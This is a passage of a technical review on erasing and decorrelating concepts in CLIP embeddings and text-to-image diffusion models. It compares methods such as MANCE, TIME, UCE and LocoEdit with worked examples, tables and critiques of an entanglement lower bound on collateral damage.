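A step of the same length straight down the gradient would end at about (0.97, 1.96, 4.91), moving mostly along the third coordinate, where natural embeddings hardly vary. The constrained step avoids this but lowers the probe's score only about half as much, so MANCE needs more steps to erase the same amount.

MANCE doesn't guarantee that an embedding stays on the manifold. The tangent space is flat, so each step along it leaves a curved manifold slightly, and nothing brings the embedding back. MANCE also limits each step by the distance from the embedding's current position to its neighbours, so an embedding that drifts away from the natural ones can take longer steps.

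The formula also gives the same result for −û as for û. The sign of the embedding's component along û determines which way the embedding moves, so a step can raise the probe's score instead of lowering it.

The strongest variant, MANCE++, applies two linear edits before the first round. One is LEACE, and the other deletes the two directions in which the variance differs most between embeddings with and without the concept. Neither edit is constrained to the manifold.

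### Eighty tests on CelebA

Avitan and colleagues erased each of CelebA's 40 facial attributes from the embeddings of a small CLIP model. They tested each erasure twice, once against the five attributes least correlated with the target and once against the five most correlated. For "male", the most correlated attributes include lipstick and heavy makeup, and the least correlated include straight hair and narrow eyes. Each test used 1,200 training images and 300 test images.

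Leakage is the accuracy of a new probe for the erased attribute minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. An edit is within a 3-point budget if average accuracy on the five controls falls by at most 3 percentage points. The table first gives the number of attributes erased to within half a point of chance, out of those for which the method stayed within budget. It then gives the mean leakage over all the attributes for which the method stayed within budget. Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear method.

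| Method, 3-point budget | Least-correlated controls | Most-correlated controls |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 16 of 40, leakage 6.4 | 16 of 37, leakage 6.2 |
| Obliviator | 29 of 29, leakage 0.0 | 15 of 15, leakage 0.0 |
| MANCE | 35 of 40, leakage 1.3 | 30 of 40, leakage 2.9 |
| MANCE++ | 39 of 40, leakage 0.0 | 28 of 34, leakage 2.6 |
| MANCE++ without the constraint | 28 of 39, leakage 2.9 | 10 of 20, leakage 7.4 |

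Obliviator's perfect leakage score covers only the attributes it erased within budget. With the most-correlated controls, it exceeded the budget for 25 of the 40 attributes, so MANCE++ successfully erased nearly twice as many as Obliviator did.

The MANCE variants also differ in how much damage they do. With the most-correlated controls and a 1-point budget, plain MANCE erased 23 attributes and MANCE++ erased 15. With a 10-point budget, plain MANCE erased 31 and MANCE++ erased 36. This fits the hypothesis, because the two edits that MANCE++ adds are unconstrained. However, plain MANCE starts with small steps, which makes a tight budget easier to meet.

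The comparison in the last row is meant to test the hypothesis directly, but the two methods take steps of different lengths. The unconstrained version drops the limit on each embedding's step and uses a fixed λ of 29.31, the average that MANCE++ chose in separate tests on language models. Using the same average λ doesn't give the same average step. Suppose two embeddings have components of 0.002 and 0.1 along û, and each may move by 0.1. MANCE would set λ to 50 and 1, an average of 25.5. If the unconstrained version uses the same formula with λ fixed at 25.5, its steps are 0.051 and 2.55, on average 13 times as long as MANCE's. Some of the unconstrained version's damage may therefore come from oversized steps. A fairer comparison would use the full gradient but keep the limit on each step.

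Chance-level accuracy is also a weak standard of erasure for rare attributes. If 2% of faces are bald, a probe that always answers "not bald" is 98% accurate, even if its scores rank bald faces well above the others. By this standard, LEACE erased 16 attributes completely. He et al. measured ranking instead of accuracy and found that, after LEACE, small neural networks could still recover CelebA attributes well.

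Avitan and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best round for each budget from the test results. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one.

The control scores are limited too, because they are averages and can hide a large loss on one control. They also leave out concepts without labels, such as the person's identity. The embeddings have 768 coordinates, which is this CLIP model's width before the projection into the space shared with captions, so the tests don't show how the edits affect zero-shot classification or image search.

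The evidence for a low-dimensional manifold comes from language models and is mixed. The estimated local dimension was 34 to 53 in a dataset about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but 365 to 461 in a dataset of biographies used to erase gender.

### When the manifold contains the correlation

If ducks and ponds nearly always appear together, natural embeddings may vary mainly along a direction that changes both. An edit that follows the manifold would then remove some of the duck along with the pond.

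A two-coordinate example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the first coordinate represents the bird and the second the background, each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The standard deviation is √1.9 ≈ 1.38 along the diagonal, where bird and background change together, and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 across it. A probe for the background has the gradient (0, 1), which combines the two directions equally. Weighting each direction by its standard deviation gives a vector proportional to (0.63, 1), so MANCE changes the bird by 0.63 for every unit it changes the background. If the tangent space includes only the diagonal, both change by the same amount.

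The correlation may be weaker among near neighbours than in the whole collection, for instance if a duck's nearest neighbours are all ducks. But for a duck in a forest, there may be too few similar photographs to form a neighbourhood. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a search for 100 neighbours would have to include images from other groups. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the manifold gets worse where natural embeddings are sparse.

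On CelebA, MANCE++ fails on strongly correlated attributes. Five attributes (male, lipstick, heavy makeup, smiling and high cheekbones) have a correlation of at least 0.69 with another attribute. With the most-correlated controls, MANCE++ could not bring any of these five to chance within the 5-point budget. Of the other 35, only "attractive" had more than one point of leakage. For "male", leakage was 37.3 points at both the 3-point and 5-point budgets, with or without the manifold constraint. With the least-correlated controls, MANCE++ erased "male" completely within a 1-point budget.

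No edit could fully pass this test, so these failures don't prove that the manifold is the problem. If half the faces are female, half wear lipstick, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, they agree in 90% of images. As long as lipstick stays perfectly readable, a probe can use it to guess gender with 90% accuracy, which is 40 points above chance. This is what He and colleagues would call imputation. Decorrelation requires only that, among faces with lipstick, the lipstick score not depend on gender, which is more achievable. Avitan and colleagues did not measure this, so a successful decorrelation could look like a failure in their results.

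Moderate correlations caused fewer problems. "Mouth slightly open" has a correlation of 0.53 with "smiling". At the 5-point budget, the unconstrained version left 12.7 points of leakage, while MANCE++ ended 0.7 points below chance. The constraint may help even when concepts are correlated, although the unequal step sizes also affect this comparison.

An editor could test the objection without retraining CLIP by changing which images MANCE uses as neighbours. Suppose the reference images include equal numbers of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the two-coordinate example, this removes the correlation and makes the spread the same in every direction, so the weighted gradient stays at (0, 1). If balancing the images reduced the damage to the bird concept, the problem would have been the choice of photographs; if it didn't, the encoder itself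 probably ties the two concepts together. The proposal is untested and needs labels for both concepts.

### Object swaps and text-guided edits

Work on how CLIP combines concepts gives some evidence that a linear edit can produce an embedding close to a natural one. Uselis and colleagues took CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects, subtracted the average vector for one object and added the vector for another. They counted the edit as successful if the closest real embedding was that of the intended scene. On CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, the success rate rounded to 100%, and it was 97% when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects. On PUG:SPARE, another synthetic collection, the success rate was 86%.

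This suggests that CLIP's manifold is flat enough for some linear edits to stay on it. But the synthetic collections contain every combination of objects, so there was always an embedding of the intended scene for the edited embedding to match. With photographs in which one combination is rare, the same subtraction and addition might produce an embedding far from any natural one.

Uselis and colleagues also studied concept binding, the ability to represent which properties belong to the same object. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from a list of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations not in the training data. The predicted embeddings usually showed which colours and shapes were present, but for image encoders they identified the right combinations at most 20% of the time. CLIP's vector for a red cube therefore doesn't seem to follow from "red"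 and "cube" by a simple rule.

If CLIP represents the pond in a picture of a duck as a second object, swapping one background vector for another may work for any bird. If it treats "on water" more like a property of the duck, as colour is a property of a cube, an editor may need examples of the exact combination they want.

An edit can also depend on what the user is looking for. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split an image's embedding into parts. A small network takes a caption, gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the embedding from the weighted parts. In principle, the caption "a waterbird" could suppress the pond, while "a duck on a pond" would keep it. This would suit decorrelation, because the original embedding would still contain both concepts.

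To test how selective the edits are, Mahajan and colleagues used images whose captions name two objects and edited each image once for each object. The result was closer to the chosen object 79.4% of the time. When the network masked CLIP's coordinates directly, without the autoencoder, this fell to 55.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the autoencoder hardly improved caption retrieval. On a set of photographs with long captions, CLIP ranked the right caption first 20.4% of the time, and editing raised this to 24.5% with the autoencoder and 24.3% without it.

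Mahajan and colleagues train the edit to bring an image's embedding closer to its caption's, without trying to keep it near the embeddings of natural images. The average similarity between the two rose from 0.417 to 0.470 on a standard collection of captioned photographs. If the edit moves embeddings off the image manifold, then leaving the manifold can be useful for some tasks. But they didn't measure distance from the manifold, and they also fine-tuned the text encoder, which may explain part of the increase in similarity.

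Their tests also leave out unwanted correlations such as those in Waterbirds. If ducks nearly always appear with ponds in its training images, the autoencoder may learn a single part for both, and no mask could then separate them.

How strongly CLIP represents a concept may also affect how well an edit works. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on colour words printed in the wrong colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time but the ink colour about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters, about 78% of the answers matched the ink, so CLIP can detect the colour, but a real word overrides it.

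Teker and colleagues report that moving image embeddings along directions related to words reliably changed CLIP's preferences, while directions related to colour worked far less well. MANCE may also work less well on weakly represented concepts, because it gives less weight to directions with little variance.

### On-manifold editing in diffusion models

Image generators can pull an edited image back toward the manifold, but MANCE has no equivalent step. *GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model's own denoiser. It makes small changes to the starting noise, generates an image from each version, and treats the main differences between these images as the local tangent directions. It then moves the image a short way along these directions, adds a little noise and denoises it again. It re-estimates the directions as the image changes.

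Because the method generates the neighbours, it also doesn't have to find them in a collection, which could help where photographs are sparse. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the estimated directions. The error can grow with the manifold's curvature, the size of the changes to the noise, and the distance between the generated images and the manifold.

The denoising step that returns an edited image to the manifold may also restore the correlation the edit was meant to remove. If the generator has learned to associate ducks with ponds, denoising a duck on a lawn may bring back some of the water. The "manifold" here is the generator's learned approximation of natural images, which includes its unwanted correlations. Each edit also changes only one image and leaves the generator unchanged.

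### Retraining to change the manifold

MANCE and TEVI don't change CLIP's image encoder, so the manifold stays the same. Removing the link between ducks and ponds from the manifold itself would require retraining the encoder.

Such retraining would need images of all four combinations of bird and background, with captions that name both. It would also need an objective that rewards decorrelation without erasing the background, and a penalty for moving the embeddings of unrelated images.

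Some evidence suggests that a model doesn't have to see every combination of properties in training. Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-like models from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on objects with combinations they hadn't seen. The models became accurate after seeing about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest test, of 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen grew from 30% to 40%.

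This suggests training on many combinations of animals and backgrounds, not only on ducks in forests. But the models learned which properties belong together, which is different from ignoring a correlation in the data. They also started from random weights, and an existing CLIP model may be harder to change.

Qu and Xie did fine-tune an existing CLIP model, which nearly removed the effect of small pasted objects on accuracy. However, they covered many pairs of objects at once and did not study how the embeddings had moved. Neither study retrained CLIP for one chosen pair of concepts and then examined the manifold, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment.

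A fair test would compare the old and new encoders on photographs with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. In ordinary photographs, ducks appear mostly on water, so bird and background would be correlated in the embeddings even if the new encoder treated them independently.

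## Editing text-to-image generators, and the damage to related concepts

Retraining an encoder to separate two concepts takes a lot of compute, but an editor can rewrite the key and value matrices in an image generator's cross-attention layers in under a second. These matrices take only the encoded prompt as input, so the token "doctor" in a given prompt produces the same key and value at every denoising step. An editor can therefore choose what the word should produce and solve an equation for the new weights.

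### TIME and Unified Concept Editing

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method of this kind called TIME. The editor supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". Let cᵢ be the vector of a token in the first prompt and cᵢ* the vector of the same token in the second. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the second vector for "roses" already carries some blue. If W₀ is the original matrix, TIME looks for the matrix W that minimises

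Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The sum makes "roses" act like "blue roses", while the λ term keeps the weights close to their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, which is why researchers call this a closed-form edit:

W = (λW₀ + Σᵢ W₀cᵢ* cᵢᵀ) (λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

TIME edits the key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds.

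In a test of 104 edits, such as making dogs green by default, the new attribute appeared in 88.1% of images for the edited prompt and 69.0% of images for related prompts such as "a puppy". But for prompts the edits were meant to leave unchanged, such as "a cat", the share of correct images fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. The usual measures of overall quality did not reflect this damage. FID, where lower is better, improved from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88.

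Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. Let E be the concepts to edit and P the concepts to preserve. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, minimises

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

and the solution is

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The target vᵢ* depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, for instance, the editor makes the artist's name produce what "art" produced before the edit.

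### A worked example

A single row of a weight matrix can show what the preserve list does. Suppose the old row is (1, 0) and the concept to edit has the text vector (1, 0). This input vector is the "key" by which the edit identifies the concept. The row's output for this concept is 1 and must become 0. A neighbouring concept has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and its output must stay at 0.8.

UCE's formula first multiplies each vector by its desired output and adds the results, which gives 0 · (1, 0) + 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). It then inverts the matrix with rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and multiplies (0.64, 0.48) by the inverse to get the new row, (0, 1.33). This row produces both desired outputs exactly, 0 for (1, 0) and 1.33 × 0.6 = 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6).

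The output for a third concept, (0.6, 0.8), which the editor didn't list, rises from 0.6 to 1.07. The table compares this with TIME and with a version of UCE that also has TIME's penalty, both with λ = 0.1.

| Text vector | Before | TIME | UCE | UCE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to edit | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| (0.8, 0.6), to preserve | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| (0.6, 0.8), not listed | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.79 |

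TIME lowers both neighbours along with the edited concept. UCE protects the listed neighbour but makes the unlisted one overshoot. The penalty reduces the overshoot, but it also makes the edit less complete and removes some of the listed neighbour's output.

The overshoot grows as the edited and preserved concepts get closer. If the preserved vector were (0.96, 0.28), the new row would be (0, 3.43), and the unlisted output would rise to 2.74. The edit can separate the two concepts only through the small component in which they differ, so it must multiply that component by a large number.

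Stable Diffusion 1.4 has text vectors with 768 coordinates, which leaves much more room to separate concepts. But UCE's matrix then has an inverse only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore describes the objective with a third term, which guarantees that the inverse exists and helps with preservation.

### Choosing what to preserve

Preserve lists take a lot of work to write. *MIST* (2024) points out that earlier edits needed a list of 225 professions to protect the others while debiasing one, such as firefighter. MIST instead edits the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, because this vector summarises the whole prompt. This aims to change the general impression of "a firefighter" without rewriting the word itself.

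*ACE* (2025) uses a null-space projection, which restricts the weight change to directions at right angles to the preserved vectors. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it uses a projection of dimension 500, out of 768. The projection keeps the preserved outputs fixed but doesn't by itself prevent overshoot. In the worked example, the only direction at right angles to (0.8, 0.6) is (−0.6, 0.8), and changing the row along it until the edited output is 0 gives (0, 1.33) again.

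In their own tests, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns, without a preserve list. A classifier's accuracy on the erased objects fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. But churches and golf balls aren't closely related, so the test doesn't measure how erasing churches affects a similar concept such as cathedrals.

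They also erased up to 1,000 artists at once, preserving the rest of the 1,000. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.08, against 31.32 for the unedited model. With 500 erased, it was 21.06, and FID had risen from 14.49 to 72.40. The paper suggests that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to produce good images. But the preserve list also shrinks as the erase list grows, so protecting fewer concepts may partly explain the collapse.

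### Edits at located layers

TIME and UCE change every cross-attention layer. If only a few layers control a concept, an editor could change just those. DiffQuickFix, the editing method from the 2023 causal-tracing study of Stable Diffusion, applies a small closed-form update to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, which affects every later part of the generator. But the method requires a single causal layer, and SD-XL and DeepFloyd do not have one.

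LocoEdit, by Basu and colleagues, edits the cross-attention layers that LocoGen identifies. It solves TIME's least-squares problem for those layers only, using one vector per prompt, taken from the subject's last token. Solving for many prompts together lets the edit cover houses, fields and towns in the same style.

LocoEdit removed styles more strongly in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. It updated facts with similar success in all four. Basu and colleagues trace LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd to the T5 text encoder, which spreads information about the subject to later tokens that LocoEdit leaves unchanged.

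Basu and colleagues report that editing the located layers worked better than editing all the layers, and that LocoEdit performed about as well as earlier methods. Localisation therefore helped them extend editing to newer generators, but didn't outperform the methods that already worked on Stable Diffusion. A located edit still uses the equation to replace the output for one word with another output, and the outputs for neighbouring words in the same layers can still shift.

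### Rebalancing an attribute

The edits closest to decorrelation only change how often an attribute appears by default, whereas erasing a style removes a concept. Orgad and colleagues used TIME to move prompts for professions toward the less stereotypical gender, such as "a CEO" toward "a female CEO". They searched for the λ that gave an even gender split on a validation prompt. The table gives the share of images showing women for test prompts such as "a CEO laughing".

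| Profession | Unedited | Edited alone | All professions edited together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |

The measure of bias is |p − 0.5| / 0.5, where p is the share of pictures that show women, so 0 is an even split and 1 means every picture shows the same gender. Over 35 professions, editing each profession alone cut the average bias from 0.57 to 0.28, but editing all of them together cut it only to 0.48. The edits interfere with one another, most strongly between professions with the same stereotype. For example, an edit that made developers more often female also made CEOs more often female.

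Adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random did better than either version, bringing the average to 0.142 without changing any weights. However, a service that rewrites prompts this way has to recognise when the prompt already determines the gender. The random prefix would sometimes turn "a pregnant doctor" into "a pregnant male doctor", whereas the generator still drew only women for "a pregnant doctor" after Orgad and colleagues debiased "physician".

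They also tested whether the model still follows explicit requests for a gender, which decorrelation requires. After edits toward men, the prompt "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. In the corresponding test for edits toward women, the success rate fell from 94% to 88.4%. This drop is moderate and may depend on how strong the edit is.

UCE's debiasing variant gives "doctor" a target that contains some of each attribute:

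v* = W₀ (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here c is the vector for "doctor", a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female", and the α's set how much of each to add. The edit doesn't delete gender from the picture. It offsets the average pull toward men, so that the random starting noise decides more often who appears. UCE finds the α's by trial:

1. Generate images for each profession and let CLIP classify the gender.
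2. Move any profession within 5 percentage points of the desired ratio to the preserve list.
3. For the rest, adjust the α's in proportion to the remaining imbalance and solve the closed-form edit again.
4. Repeat until no profession remains on the edit list.

(As printed, the adjustment in the third step favours the gender that is already too common, so the step size has to be negative for the method to work.)

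Moving finished professions to the preserve list keeps later edits from undoing earlier ones. Over 35 professions, UCE reduced the average bias from 0.67 to 0.22, equivalent to moving from a split of about 84/16 to one of 61/39. For doctors, the bias fell from 0.78 to 0.20. TIME reached an average of 0.44 in the same test, or 0.31 with UCE's preservation term added. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.05 on 250 images by chance, so UCE's result still reflects a real imbalance.

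CLIP scored the pictures in both the tuning and the final test, so part of the gain could come from pictures that fit CLIP's representation of a woman. Gandikota and colleagues also found that attributes bring their own associations. Stable Diffusion produced men in 48% of pictures for "a black person" but 96% for "a native american person". Adding "a native american person" to "doctor" to balance race could therefore make the doctors in the pictures more often male. The prompt "successful person" produced men 88% of the time, compared with 50% for "person".

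### Sparse features and newer generators

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust a few internal features during image generation. DiffLens (Shi et al., 2025) identifies features in a diffusion model that drive an attribute such as gender, then strengthens or weakens them to change the mix of people in the images. This is closer to decorrelation than to erasure, because the features remain available for prompts that specify a gender.

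SAeUron, another method from 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features most specific to a concept, then erases the concept by setting those features to zero during generation. The method depends on the autoencoder's dictionary of features. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), Wang and colleagues could test it on only four of their five targets because the released dictionary had no features for castles.

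Two methods from 2026 apply sparsity to the weights instead. TRUST, a fine-tuning method, updates only neurons that it associates with the target. SPACE, the method in *Empty SPACE*, repeats a UCE-style update to produce key and value matrices with many zeros. Neither kind of sparsity guarantees that an edit affects only one concept, since a single neuron or weight can contribute to many concepts.

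Newer generators also limit the closed-form approach. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) chose UCE and LocoEdit as baselines because they work on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It left out MACE because that method needs a diffusion model to train its small adapters, one for each of up to 100 concepts, before merging them in closed form. The closed-form approach is also poorly suited to FLUX, which updates the prompt vectors in every block, so after the first block a word has no single fixed input for the equation to target.

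### A lower bound on the damage

The worked example made it look as if a better preserve list, or more dimensions, might solve the problem of damaged neighbours. Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap inside the generator. They record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and average it over the image, which gives one vector per prompt. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from prompts whose pictures show that concept. They enlarge each region by a small radius and define the entanglement coefficient

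κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts share / volume of the target's region

κ ranges from 0, when no other concept overlaps the target's region, to 1, when other concepts cover all of it. These volumes can't be measured directly, so the researchers estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept, as the fraction of the target's vectors that lie close to a neighbouring concept's vector.

Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited generator still draws the target. Let γ be a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts, on average. The theorem says that

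γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

where L is the largest change in the probability of drawing a concept per unit of movement in the activations. Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 for their layer. With ε = 0.05, the bound requires an average movement of at least 4.4 units for horse, with κ = 0.81, and 1.5 units for castle, with κ = 0.27.

The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that used to produce the target must now produce it with probability ε at most. Since the probability changes by at most L per unit, the prompt's activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
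2. Other concepts have prompts in the shared part of the region, and the edit moves those by at least the same distance.
3. At least a fraction κ of all prompts about other concepts fall in the shared part, so the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

The first step is plausible if the probability changes smoothly. Wang and colleagues found no violation of this when they varied prompts on the unedited model, but the proof compares the unedited model with an edited one. They also assume that erasing a concept moves its activations by at least some minimum distance, which was true of all six methods they checked.

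The second step is weaker because it assumes that an edit moves nearby activations in similar ways, "by continuity". But the edit can act on the words before they reach this layer. If it changes what "horse" produces and leaves "donkey" alone, the activations for the two prompts can move by very different amounts, even if they were close together before the edit.

The third step relies on a very strong assumption that appears only in the appendix. κ is a share of the target's region, but the step needs a share of the prompts about all other concepts. Among the 65 concepts in the paper's own tests, horse has seven neighbours out of the other 64. If only those seven overlap with horse, at most 11% of prompts spread evenly across those 64 can fall in the shared part, not 81%. The bound makes more sense for close neighbours than for all other concepts. Even then, it limits how far activations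 move, not how much worse the pictures get.

### Tests of thirteen methods

Because the theorem needs such strong assumptions, most of the evidence comes from the experiments. Wang and colleagues applied thirteen erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets, and used CLIP to classify the generated images. The table gives the share of direct requests for the target that no longer produced it, and the edited model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts as a percentage of the unedited model's.

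| Method | How it works | Target suppressed | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Adversarial fine-tuning | 98.5% | 71.5% |
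| STEREO | Adversarial fine-tuning | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| SEOT | Change during generation | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| SAeUron | Change during generation | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| SLD | Change during generation | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| SAFREE | Change during generation | 91.4% | 64.7% |

No method suppressed more than 90% of direct requests while keeping more than 80% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts. Indirect prompts, which describe the target's usual surroundings without naming it, produced the target 58.7% of the time in the unedited model, 24.5% after SEOT and 3.5% after STEREO. SEOT makes a narrow change to the prompt's embedding, so the model can still generate the concept in other ways. STEREO searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and suppresses everything in the space they span, which includes much of what the model needs to generate neighbouring concepts.

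The contrast between SEOT and STEREO fits the theorem, but STEREO's damage is far greater than strong erasure seems to require. SLD suppressed almost as many direct requests, let the target through in only 0.5% of indirect ones, and kept 58.8% of the neighbours' accuracy, compared with 18.0% for STEREO. Overlap may set a minimum for the damage, but the choice of method can clearly add a lot more. The results for SAeUron also do not fit well with the paper's summary that sparse methods preserve neighbours. SAeUron kept 59.0% of the neighbours' accuracy on average, with large differences between targets, and let the target through in 27.6% of indirect prompts.

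Damage also rose with overlap. STEREO kept 32.0% of the neighbours' accuracy for castle (κ = 0.27), 27.6% for cat (0.77), 14.7% for horse (0.81), 13.8% for bear (0.82) and 1.8% for dog (0.89). This is the order the theorem predicts, but the score for dog may reflect successful erasure more than damage. Its neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so an edit that erases dogs ought to remove them too. Castle's neighbours, such as palace and cathedral, are different buildings.

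The same problem inflates κ for horse, whose neighbours include mares. Donkeys alone cover 41% of the horse region, so the overlap between horse and other animals could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.81.

Tests with snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car give weaker support. Averaged over four methods, the neighbours' accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

Wang and colleagues also tested the formula directly by measuring how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The average movement was 75.9 for castle and 257.0 for dog, almost exactly in proportion to κ. But they measured movement and κ in different layers, and the theorem requires the same layer for both. In the layer where they measured movement, κ was 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat and 0.76 for dog. With these values, the ratio of κ to movement varies more than threefold between targets, so the two are no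 longer proportional. κ also depends on the denoising step. At step 10 of 50, castle's κ was 0.77, close to that of the animals.

The selective damage to neighbours occurs even in a model where the formula can't be usefully applied. On SDXL, the fine-tuning method ESD kept 90.9% of the neighbours' accuracy for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog, in the order that κ predicts for that model. On FLUX, it kept only 35.6% to 40.5% of the neighbours' accuracy, but at least 95.3% of the accuracy on unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues couldn't obtain a meaningful κ for FLUX because their estimate was close to 1 even for unrelated pairs.

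### Side effects beyond close neighbours

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found broader damage with a larger set of prompts. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red metallic chair", to make 5,056 prompts, with four pictures for each. They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often CLIP found the requested object in the pictures.

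| Method | Concepts to erase (lower is better) | All other concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

Three other models used as judges gave similar results. UCE preserved other concepts best in both studies, but it still lost about 25 points here. As Wang and colleagues also found, the damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, erasing "red car" also affected "red bus".

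However, the table doesn't show their trade-off, because SPM and ESD erased least and damaged other concepts most. This result is consistent with a lower bound on damage, since a method can always do worse than the minimum. But it suggests that these methods are not close to the minimum, and that an editor could reduce the damage without erasing less.

The two studies also disagree on what counts as success. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", they expected cars to disappear too, and they count it as a failure that such subclasses evaded the erasure in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Wang and colleagues count it as damage when erasing "dog" also removes labradors. The same edit could therefore score well in one study and badly in the other. To interpret either score, an editor first has to decide which subclasses belong to the concept.

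Attribute leakage is the most worrying side effect for decorrelation, because an edit that removes one unwanted link might create another. After Saha and colleagues erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Across the methods, this kind of leakage was 17% to 26% higher than in the unedited model.

### Does the bound limit decorrelation?

The theorem is about erasure, so applying it to decorrelation is an inference from its formula, and none of the thirteen-method tests covers decorrelation. A decorrelated generator still draws men on request, so the highest probability of a man over all prompts stays near 1. This makes ε close to 1 and the bound κ(1 − ε)/L close to 0. Taken literally, the theorem places almost no limit on decorrelation.

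A weaker limit may still apply, because the edit has to change the pictures for "a doctor". Suppose 89% of them show men and the target is 50%. By the reasoning in the first step of the proof, the activations for this prompt must move by at least 0.39/L. Erasing a concept down to ε = 0.05 takes 0.95/L, more than twice as much. If the edit also moves nearby prompts such as "a nurse" or "a scientist", the pictures for those professions will change too. TIME's edit to developers also affected CEOs, which suggests that this happens.

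Not every such shift is harmful. Drawing more women as CEOs reduces a stereotype, while drawing more women as nurses strengthens one. The bound applies only to the size of the shift, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Wang and colleagues define a concept's region as the set of prompts whose pictures show that concept. If "a duck" nearly always produces a pond, most duck prompts are also in the pond region. That overlap is the unwanted link, and a successful edit should reduce it. The overlap that could cause damage is the one between ducks and swans, because an edit that removes the pond from pictures of one may change pictures of the other.

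An experiment on professions could test this inference. A researcher would estimate how much each profession's activations overlap with those of the others, rebalance one profession at a time to the same degree, and measure how much the rest change. If professions with more overlap showed more unwanted changes, the geometry would limit decorrelation too, though probably less severely than it limits erasure.
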